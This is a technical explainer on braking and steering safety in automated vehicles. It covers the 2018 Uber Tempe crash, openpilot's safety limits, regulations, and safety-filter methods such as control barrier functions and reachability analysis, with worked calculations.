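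On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, records what the software did in the last few seconds before the impact.

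The last column below gives the steady deceleration that would have stopped the car before it reached the pedestrian, calculated as v²/(2d) from the speeds and positions in that record.

| Time before impact | Speed | How the software classified the pedestrian | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle driving along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
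| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Stationary bicycle, not in the car's path | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown stationary object, partly in the car's path | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | 8.5 m/s² |

At 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 50 m away and moving at about 20 m/s, almost the same distance and speed as the stopping car in this report. Braking at 4 m/s² would have been enough to stop in time, but the software predicted no collision. At 1.5 s, it planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 s, that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

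#### What the emergency rule did

ATG's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk beyond ±5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. ATG told investigators it added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

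If the hazard remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

As a result, the software could brake much less when the danger was slightly greater. Within both limits, a car at 20 m/s needs 42 m to stop. The software would stop in time for an obstacle that appeared 42 m ahead. At 41 m, it would wait for a second and then slow down gently, although braking within the limits from the start would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 mph.

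In Tempe, the suppression ended 0.2 s before impact. The alarm then sounded, and the operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

#### How much the limits mattered

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Its speed was 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed at the same point would have been

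√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or about 18 mph.

With the jerk limit, the deceleration would have been 5t after t seconds, the speed 19.3 − 2.5t², and the distance covered 19.3t − (5/6)t³. The car would have covered 22 m in about 1.2 s, before its deceleration reached the full 7 m/s², and would still have been moving at 15.6 m/s, or about 35 mph.

The table compares these results with other calculated cases. The last column compares the impact energy in each case with that of the actual impact at 39 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed.

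| Response from 22 m away | Speed at the point of impact | Energy compared with the actual crash |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 80% |
| Braking at up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 24 mph | 37% |
| Braking at 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph | 21% |
| Braking at 9 m/s² immediately | 0 mph (stops about 1 m short) | 0% |

The last row uses the average braking that the Tempe police measured for this car on this road, 0.92 g or about 9 m/s². Real brakes take time to respond, and with the 0.2 s time constant from the previous section, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 15 mph. The physical brakes could therefore have prevented most of the harm even at this late stage, but the software's limits did not let the car brake that hard.

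The one-second delay mattered even more. When it ended, the car was less than 4 m away, and immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

Braking also gives a moving pedestrian more time to get out of the way. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 22 m away, it would have arrived about 0.4 s later, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 0.6 m in that time. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17 of them, the pedestrian had moved out of the car's path by the time it arrived, and in the other three the car hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

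ATG had switched off that Volvo system whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

#### The earlier failures

The braking limits were the last of several failures. The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact, but for the next 4.4 s the software did not predict a collision. It kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the object was steadily crossing the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although ATG trained its operators for that possibility.

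If the software had predicted the pedestrian's path just over 2 s before impact, the car could have stopped in time within its existing limits. It needed a higher braking limit only because the prediction came so late.

NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and respond. ATG had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash and rarely reviewed video from the in-car cameras. NTSB said the contributing factors included ATG's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

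These failures also undermined the reason for the one-second delay. ATG relied on the operator to act during that second, but the software gave no warning when the delay began.

#### What ATG changed

ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. It had first shortened the suppression period and then removed it. The software could now brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and ATG raised the jerk limit to ±20 m/s³. The software also kept an object's history when its classification changed, and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. ATG left Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which system should have priority. It brought back the second operator and installed cameras that warned an operator who looked away for several seconds.

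ATG reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. That is limited evidence, because the company was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

ATG also simulated the crash with newer software. According to the company, the car recognised the pedestrian from about 88 m away and began braking more than 4 s before the original time of impact, which prevented the collision. Steady braking at 2.3 m/s² is enough from that distance, so the improvement in this simulation came from better recognition, and the higher jerk limit would hardly have mattered.

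### Braking for no reason

ATG's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 10,000 km, and its software wrongly detects one every 100 km. About 99% of its emergency alarms are then false. If the car brakes hard each time, it may endanger the traffic behind it far more often than it prevents a collision.

The danger of a false alarm depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose another car follows 20 m behind, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react before braking at 7 m/s². If the front car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² for no reason, the car behind hits it with a speed difference of 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. If the front car can brake at only 3.5 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 12 m and the cars don't touch. In a real emergency, however, that limit would make the front car overrun the stop line.

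In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into unexpected braking, covering about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed the investigation on 2 July 2026. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA had 300 reports when the investigation began. It received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure.

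NHTSA said it closed the case mainly because reports had dropped sharply and the braking had shown little hazard. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. NHTSA also said that the cars had kept their lane position and that the distance to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

These numbers count reports, not how often the cars braked without cause, and drivers may stop reporting a fault they are used to. The initial 300 reports accumulated before the investigation opened, so they are not directly comparable with the later annual figures. Still, 19 reports in a year from 695,000 cars is about one for every 37,000 cars, and a problem that remained common would probably have produced more.

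In another case, needless braking did lead to collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2024, after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists rear-ended them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to update their software. Neither case shows that a learned model of the car's dynamics caused the braking. A car can brake needlessly because it has misread a shadow or misjudged another vehicle's path, even if it predicts its own motion perfectly.

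### openpilot's separate safety code

In openpilot, the driver-assistance program described earlier, a neural network plans the driving, but a separate program controls which commands reach the car. That program runs on a microcontroller in the panda, an interface device between openpilot's main computer and the car's CAN bus.

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma sets out three principles. The driver must always pay attention, always be able to retake control immediately, and have time to react before the car changes its path. A driver-monitoring camera supports the first, and the panda enforces the other two.

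For the second principle, the panda keeps a variable that records whether openpilot may control the car. Turning on cruise control sets the variable, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake pedal clears it. While the variable is cleared, the panda blocks control messages, whatever the neural network outputs. According to *opendbc*, the project that contains the safety code, the panda also starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until the software selects a set of rules for the car.

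#### The numerical limits

For the third principle, the panda limits the commands themselves. Openpilot's published code limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². Comma's documentation page *Safety* states that the steering limits follow two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control, and that they allow the car to move 1 m sideways after 0.9 s of maximum steering.

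The first standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, gives example limits of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for sideways jerk. If the full 3 m/s² acted immediately, the car would move 1 m in

√(2 × 1/3) ≈ 0.8 s.

If the acceleration built up at 5 m/s³, the same movement would take about 1.1 s. Comma's figure of 0.9 s is between these two times.

A limit on sideways acceleration can't be a single steering angle, because the acceleration in a curve is v²/R, where R is the radius. The steering angle that produces a given acceleration therefore shrinks with the square of the speed. For a car whose axles are 2.9 m apart, a limit of 3 m/s² allows roughly:

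| Speed | Tightest curve | Angle of the front wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 33 m radius | 5.0° |
| 20 m/s | 133 m radius | 1.2° |
| 30 m/s | 300 m radius | 0.6° |

A fixed limit of 0.6° would be safe on a motorway but would stop the car from following a bend in a town. In *openpilot 0.9.9*, released in 2025, comma redesigned this check to allow the same maximum sideways acceleration and jerk at every speed. The company introduced the new check on Teslas and planned to extend it to other cars that accept steering-angle commands.

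Small limits also make it less likely that braking and steering together will exceed the grip of the tyres. At openpilot's limits, braking at 3.5 m/s² while cornering at 3 m/s² needs √(3.5² + 3²) ≈ 4.6 m/s² of grip. That is slightly less than the 4.9 m/s² available on wet stone, so the tyres have enough grip on most roads, though not on ice.

#### What the separation protects

The safety code is small enough to test thoroughly. Its developers check it against MISRA C, a set of programming rules for safety-related software, and test the logic for every supported type of car. The tests have to run every line at least once. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the code is correct for every input, but engineers can't test a neural network with millions of parameters nearly as thoroughly.

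Comma states that none of openpilot's "functional safety" depends on the neural network. This is true in the narrow sense that if the network outputs nonsense, the car can't brake harder than 3.5 m/s² or swerve faster than the steering limits allow, and the driver can still take over. The argument for these limits stayed the same when comma replaced the MPC planner with a network in *openpilot 0.10*. But the limits don't help if the network fails to brake for a stopped lorry, because every command is within them and the panda doesn't block any.

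Comma accepts this because openpilot assists a driver. In such a system, according to comma, doing nothing is always safe because the driver must never rely on the car to act. This argument depends on the driver being attentive. In Tempe, the operator looked up about one second before impact, too late to avoid the collision. The steering limits also give a driver about one second before the car has moved a metre sideways, enough to put its wheels over the line in a typical lane.

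The low braking limit also means openpilot can't make a full emergency stop by itself. It needs at least 57 m to stop from 20 m/s, about twice as far as with hard braking. To stop sooner, the driver or the car's own emergency braking system has to brake harder. On Teslas, openpilot leaves the factory emergency braking switched on.

Since openpilot is open source, anyone can edit the limits. Comma bans users from its servers if they run versions that disable driver monitoring or the checks on excessive commands. Anyone who changes the safety code must not call the result openpilot, and must keep and pass all the safety tests. These rules discourage unsafe changes, but they can't prevent someone from installing different code.

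### What standards and regulations require

Some driver-assistance rules set numerical limits. ISO 11270 limits sideways acceleration and jerk, as described above, and requires a lane-keeping system to fade out smoothly when it hands back control. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, has a similar limit on sideways jerk of 0.5 g per second (about 4.9 m/s³), according to the *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* page of Criticality Metrics, an online catalogue of danger measures.

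ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), sets requirements for adaptive cruise control, including the basic control strategy, the driver's controls, the reaction to faults and performance tests. Batpilot, a modified version of openpilot, takes its braking-jerk limits from this standard. In batpilot's *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, the limit is 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s and 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s. The stricter limit at high speed suits cruise control, where comfort and following traffic matter most. In an emergency, with a maximum deceleration of 3.5 m/s², it would make a stop from 20 m/s about 14 m longer than with no jerk limit.

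These numbers are based on the assumption that a driver will deal with emergencies. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, states that the driver remains responsible (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). It also warns that drivers supervise a system less as it gets better, the same complacency that NTSB described after the Tempe crash.

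#### Rules for cars without a driver

A driverless car can't leave emergencies to someone else, so a low fixed limit on braking would be dangerous. Regulators have mostly required the manufacturer to show that the whole system is safe enough, rather than setting such a limit. The manufacturer does this with a structured argument and supporting evidence, which engineers call a safety case.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to S&P Global, manufacturers will need a safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. They must support their claims with simulations, track tests and real-road trials, and the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. After deployment, manufacturers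 must monitor and report its performance, and the vehicles must carry data recorders.

The standard of a competent driver doesn't translate into a single braking limit, because a competent driver brakes gently for a distant red light and as hard as possible for a child in the road. Under these rules, a manufacturer that chose thresholds like those in the Tempe car would have to justify them, for example by showing how often the software raises false alarms and how many collisions a one-second delay would cause.

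The rules do contain some numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a proposed amendment to one of the two UN texts. The amendment confirms a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in an annex table, which is much narrower than a general limit on how hard a car may brake.

The other text, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote (*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*).

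The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles. The current version dates from March 2026.

In the United States, NHTSA had no mandatory standard for automated driving or automatic emergency braking when NTSB published its findings on the Tempe crash in 2019. NHTSA asked developers to submit safety self-assessments, but submission was voluntary and did not require approval. NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars. Unlike the limits in openpilot, it sets a minimum for braking performance, by specifying tests in which the car must avoid a collision.

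## Filters that correct unsafe commands

A safety filter is software that checks each proposed command against the current state and changes the command if it would lead to danger. A fixed limit handles a request for no braking the same way 500 m from a stop line as 20 m from it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes how a command that breaks no rule now can still bring a machine into a state from which it can't avoid a failure later. For the stopping car at 20 m/s, those states begin 25 m before the line.

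### The smallest sufficient change

With an on/off brake, forbidding "release" leaves only full braking, even if gentle braking would have been enough. With a continuous range, the filter can move the command to the nearest safe value. If the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, a request for 1 m/s² becomes 2.5 and a request for 4 passes unchanged. In general, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

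|u − u_nom|²

among the commands that are safe in the current state, where u_nom is the command the controller proposed. Designers keep the change small because the controller pursues goals that the filter doesn't represent, such as comfort.

When there are several actuators, the filter spreads the correction across them. Suppose braking x and sideways acceleration y both help the car avoid an obstacle, and the safety condition is 0.6x + 0.8y ≥ 3. The controller outputs 1 m/s² of each, which gives only 1.4, so the filter changes the command to the nearest safe one, x = 1.96 and y = 2.28.

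A steering filter can bring back the sudden jump between left and right that made some learned policies hard to predict. If every angle between −3° and 3° would cause a collision, a filter that picks the nearest safe angle changes a proposed 0.1° to 3° and a proposed −0.1° to −3°.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. For the stopping car, a natural choice is the distance that would be left over after a stop,

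h = d − v²/(2b),

where b is the deceleration the designer counts on. With b = 5 m/s², a car 50 m from the line at 20 m/s has h = 50 − 40 = 10 m.

From here on, u is the car's acceleration, so braking is negative. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so h changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − v·u/b.

Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. For this car, that would mean braking at the full 5 m/s² from any distance, even a kilometre away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, replaced this with a weaker condition, which in its simplest form is

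ḣ ≥ −α·h.

The margin may now shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)·exp(−αt), so it never becomes negative. Substituting the expression for ḣ gives the rule for the car:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second, the right-hand side is 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the controller keeps commanding constant speed, the filter raises the braking to about 4.7 m/s², and the car slows to under 1 m/s about 0.2 m before the line.

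The designer chooses α. A larger value makes the filter act later and then brake more sharply:

| α (per second) | Distance at which the filter starts to act at 20 m/s | Braking required at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 50 m | 0 m/s² |
| 5 | 44 m | 0 m/s² |

In many vehicle models, the command u enters the equations of motion linearly. The safety condition is then also linear in u, so the filter can find the nearest safe command by solving a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that standard solvers handle quickly. Ames and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulations of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

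Finding a valid h is the harder part. The distance d alone wouldn't work for the car, because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the command, so braking can't affect the condition at that instant. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) gives a subtler example with an upside-down pendulum. The paper uses a valid formula to describe the pendulum's safe angles and speeds. Without the one term that combines angle and speed, the formula still looks reasonable, but in some states no motor torque can satisfy the condition.

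### Predictive filters and backup plans

A predictive filter checks commands with a simulation instead of a formula for h. It simulates one step of the proposed command, followed by a backup plan such as full braking. If the whole sequence stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, the filter lets the command through.

Suppose the filter is designed for braking at 5 m/s² and the controller commands a steady 20 m/s. At 50 m from the line, the filter accepts the command, because the car would be 48 m away after a step of 0.1 s and would need only 40 m to stop. It keeps accepting until the car is 42 m from the line, and then has to brake at 5 m/s² almost at once. The barrier with α = 1 would have started to brake gently at 60 m.

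If the car has a valid backup plan and follows its first step, the rest of that plan is a valid backup for the next state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The proof assumes that the machine moves as predicted and that the plan ends where the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely, as it can for a car that has stopped.

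The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which three backup-based filters (Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper) do not intervene. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses racing as its test case because safety at a car's physical limits requires a trade-off between speed and caution.

Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, tested a predictive filter on a simulated drifting car, whose rear tyres slide throughout a turn. A learned policy proposed how tightly the car should turn and estimated the road's friction. The filter corrected the proposed curvature, and a separate controller turned the result into steering and drive force. At every step, the filter looked ten steps ahead and minimised

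10·(κ₀ − κ_RL)² + Σ(Δκᵢ)²,

where κ_RL is the proposed curvature, κ₀ the corrected one and Δκᵢ the change between successive steps. The plan had to keep the car within 1.5 m of its path and within 0.2 radians (about 11°) of the path's direction.

The filtered policy had a 26.0% lower mean sideways deviation and a 41.7% lower mean heading error than the same kind of policy without a filter. But early in training, the car still drifted more than 5 m from its path in some episodes, which ended them. The simulated car therefore broke the 1.5 m limit even though the filter's predictions satisfied it. One likely reason is that the filter's model treated speed, slip angle and turning rate as constant over the horizon. The filter also didn't require its plan to end in a state known to be safe, which the argument above requires.

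Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could save computing time by leaving out the filter after enough training. This would keep the filter's benefit during training but remove its protection in situations that training did not cover.

### Reachability: which states can still be saved

The barrier needs a good h and the predictive filter needs a good backup plan. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis instead computes, for every state, the best outcome that any sequence of commands could achieve. If ℓ is the margin to danger, the value of a state is

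V = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ reached within the horizon.

If V is negative, no choice of actions guarantees that the machine will avoid danger. For the stopping car without disturbances, the best response is full braking, and the smallest remaining distance is d − v²/(2b). The barrier in the worked example is therefore the exact reachability answer for this car, as long as b is its true maximum deceleration.

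Few machines have such a formula. The standard method calculates V on a grid of states. With 100 values per quantity, a state described by two quantities needs 10,000 grid points, and one described by eight needs 10^16. In the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) notes that repeating the calculation for every newly observed environment takes too much computation to do while driving, and trains neural networks on solutions computed in advance.

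Several of Derajić's networks learn only a correction, which the software subtracts from the measured distance to the obstacle. For the stopping car, the true correction is v²/(2b). The correction can't be negative, so the network can never classify a state past the line as safe, however wrong it is. It can still underestimate the correction and accept a car that is 30 m away and moving too fast to stop. In simulations and in tests on ground and flying robots, these methods avoided collisions better than filters that used only geometry or hand-designed rules.

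Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested a learned reachability filter on a full-sized electric car. Their network estimates V from eight quantities that describe the car's motion, the shape of the track ahead, the assumed grip and an allowance for disturbances. At each step, the filter generates 129 candidate commands, predicts the next state for each, and keeps those for which V doesn't fall too fast. It then applies whichever of these is closest to the proposed command.

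On a closed test area, a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor at up to 20.8 m/s, with accelerations of almost 1 g. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, though a wheel could have crossed the edge without counting as a failure. The test is strong physical evidence that such a filter can work at the limits of grip, but the researchers don't claim a proof, because the network only approximates V.

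### When the filter's own model is wrong

All three designs use models to predict what a command will do, so errors in those models also affect the filters. If the road lets the stopping car brake at only 3.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the car needs 57 m to stop from 20 m/s. With 50 m left, it can no longer stop in time, but h is still 10 m and the filter requires only 2.5 m/s² of braking.

The filter can even fail to stop the car when stopping is still possible. If it starts to act 60 m from the line while the controller keeps commanding constant speed, immediate full braking would still stop the car in time. But the filter brakes gently at first, and by the time it commands more than 3.5 m/s² of braking, the car is 34 m from the line at about 17 m/s. The car crosses the line at about 7 m/s.

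Old measurements have a similar effect. With a 290 ms delay, as in one of the computing systems described earlier, the car is 5.8 m closer to the line than the filter's distance reading. The true h is then 4.2 m, and the car should be braking at almost 4 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s².

Alan and colleagues ran into the problem with a heavy truck. Their barrier filter kept a safe distance in simulation but not on the road, because the model left out complicated interactions in the braking system. They then measured these disturbances and added a term that made the truck brake earlier and harder. The revised filter met the safety requirement in both simulation and physical tests.

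Sahin and colleagues measured in simulation how wrong the assumed grip can be before their filter fails. They ran 30 trials for each combination of true and assumed friction coefficient, and these are some of the results:

| True friction | Assumed friction | Trials in which the car left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
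| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

Errors in the grip estimate of up to about 0.10 did no harm, but errors of 0.30 caused failure in roughly 90% of trials. Overestimating grip on a slippery surface was especially dangerous. Underestimating grip also caused failures, because the filter's cautious commands didn't suit a car that responded more strongly than predicted. In a fast corner, an error in either direction can therefore be unsafe, unlike in the stopping-car example, where braking earlier than necessary never makes the car miss the line.

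In the physical tests, the surface had a friction coefficient of 0.92, and the researchers varied the assumed value only between 0.80 and 1.00. The car stayed in the corridor each time, as the simulation had predicted. Nobody has tested the real car with the larger errors that were predicted to cause failures.

### Margins

The simplest way to handle model error is to assume worse conditions than expected. If the stopping car's filter assumes b = 3.5 m/s², it starts to act 77 m from the line instead of 60 m, and the car stops in time on the slippery road. But on a dry road where the brakes deliver 8 m/s², the same filter interferes about 50 m before braking becomes necessary.

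A narrow margin for error in the grip estimate can keep the loss of speed small. One version of Sahin and colleagues' filter calculated V for grip values within 10% of the estimate and used the lowest result. On simulated tracks that were not used to train the network, the car stayed in the corridor with or without this margin, which lowered the average speed from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s.

Designers can also derive the margin from measured uncertainty, using estimates like those in the section on learned models. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, do this without an accurate friction estimate. They compare the vehicle's measured response with a simple model and limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. If the brakes deliver an average deceleration of 5 m/s² overall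 but only 3.5 m/s² in the worst 5% of cases, such a filter uses a value close to 3.5.

Their guarantee is a probability for each step, so the risk of breaking the condition at least once grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking it, a controller that acts 20 times a second has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 10 seconds.

### Adapting the model while driving

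A filter can instead update its model from what the vehicle has just done. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large bank of candidate models with different values for wind, load or grip. At every step, the filter compares each model's recent predictions with the measurements. It then applies the barrier condition to the model with the smallest error, or to every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest.

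In simulation, a small drone had to descend through five gates while the wind reversed direction without warning and an unknown load increased its mass by 30%. The bank held 11,341 models, and the filter judged them on the last 0.1 s of flight. Each filter flew from the same 26 starting points:

| Filter | Flights without a collision | Flights that reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
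| Adaptive, with a margin that shrinks as data arrive | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Adaptive, with a predictor of the unknown force | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Adaptive, with a disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Fixed worst-case margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model, no margin | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The filter with the fixed worst-case margin avoided every obstacle only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 s and never came back. The comparison with the other adaptive filters is not entirely even, because they estimated only an unknown force, while the bank also accounted for how the load changes the strength of the drone's response to its motors.

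AL-Sunni and colleagues also ran physical tests. A palm-sized drone flew past an obstacle while a fan blew the drone towards it. The drone stayed outside the forbidden zone in all eight flights with adaptation, but entered it in six of eight with a fixed model. They also used the method to choose the model for a small race car's planner. On slippery plastic tyres, the car completed six laps with adaptation and crashed without it.

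The safety proof requires that the retained models include one at least as pessimistic as the truth. Suppose the models for the stopping car have maximum decelerations of 3.5, 5 and 8 m/s². As on the wet roads discussed earlier, gentle braking can't show which is right. A filter that keeps every equally good model will plan for 3.5 m/s² and be safe, but one that picks a single best model may choose 8 m/s², which is unsafe if the car can't brake that hard.

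Data about the current stretch of road may also not apply to the road ahead. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a motorway on which the car learns the friction of each stretch only after entering it. A backup plan to brake to a stop is valid on the first stretch but can lead to a collision if an obstacle lies on or beyond a slippery one.

### Filters built on world models

Some robots have no equations of motion for the filter to use, only camera images and a world model. A latent safety filter works on the world model's compressed internal representation, the latent state. Engineers train a value function like V on futures that the model predicts. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that if the model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, the value function overestimates safety and the filter intervenes too late. The paper proposes using recent prediction errors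 to build a range of plausible latent states, then using the lowest value that the function assigns to any state in that range.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adapt the filter's threshold instead. Their filter, ACoFi, predicts a safety value for the proposed action. One step later, it calculates an updated value from the new image and records by how much the first was too optimistic. From these records it takes a margin q that should cover all but a share a_t of the errors. If the prediction minus the margin is too low, a learned safe policy takes over. After each step, the share changes by

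a_{t+1} = a_t + λ(a − err_t),

where a is the error rate the designer accepts, λ sets the speed of adaptation, and err_t is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers a_t by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore balances four successes, which is how the long-run error rate settles at 20%.

This guarantee is loose over short runs. Starting from a₁ = 0.2, the paper's formula ensures that the actual rate is within 1.7 percentage points of 20% after 1,000 steps, but only within 17 points after 100. Five misses in a row bring a_t from 0.2 to zero and force a switch to the safe policy. A car moving at 20 m/s and making 20 decisions a second would travel 5 m during those five misses. The guarantee also applies to the learned safety values, so it doesn't directly limit collisions.

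Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi only in simulation. In one task, a car with three steering settings had to avoid two obstacles. With unchanged dynamics, the average number of steps with too low a safety value fell from 1.2 per run with a fixed threshold to zero. With random changes in speed and steering, it fell from 3.4 to 2.4. In the other task, a car with continuous forces on two wheels had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could:

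| Controller | Steps with too low a safety value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, a = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, a = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

Adapting the threshold made the car much safer than a fixed threshold did, by the filter's own measure. But both filters prevented the car from reaching most of the goals it reached without a filter.

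### When no command is safe

There may also be no available command that meets the filter's condition. For example, if the stopping car is 35 m from the line and travelling at 20 m/s, h is −5 m and the barrier requires braking at 6.25 m/s². If the brakes deliver at most 5 m/s², the optimisation problem has no solution. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements, along with fresh state estimates and corrective actions the machine can carry out.

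The choice of fallback strongly affects safety. When the solver failed in AL-Sunni and colleagues' drone simulation, the program passed on the controller's original command. Every collision with the three competing adaptive filters followed such a failure. The same rule could let the stopping car cross the line at 20 m/s, whereas full braking from 35 m would reduce its speed there to about 7 m/s. The gradual slowing programmed into the Tempe car was a similarly weak fallback.

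Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, designed a filter that covers both cases with one rule. A network Q learns by trial and error to estimate the worst harm that will follow from an action, where a positive value means a violation. A second network learns to correct the proposed action by minimising

|a − a_nom|² + λ·max(Q(s, a) + δ, 0),

where a_nom is the proposed action, δ is a margin and λ is a large weight. If safe actions exist, the second term can be zero, and the filter picks one close to the proposal. If none exists, the second term dominates and the filter looks for the least harmful action. For a perfectly trained filter, the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two possible actions.

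The researchers tested the FAITH filter on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of zones representing people. With FAITH, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 walking trials, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered task reward. A simpler barrier filter was just as safe but kept at most 90% of that reward.

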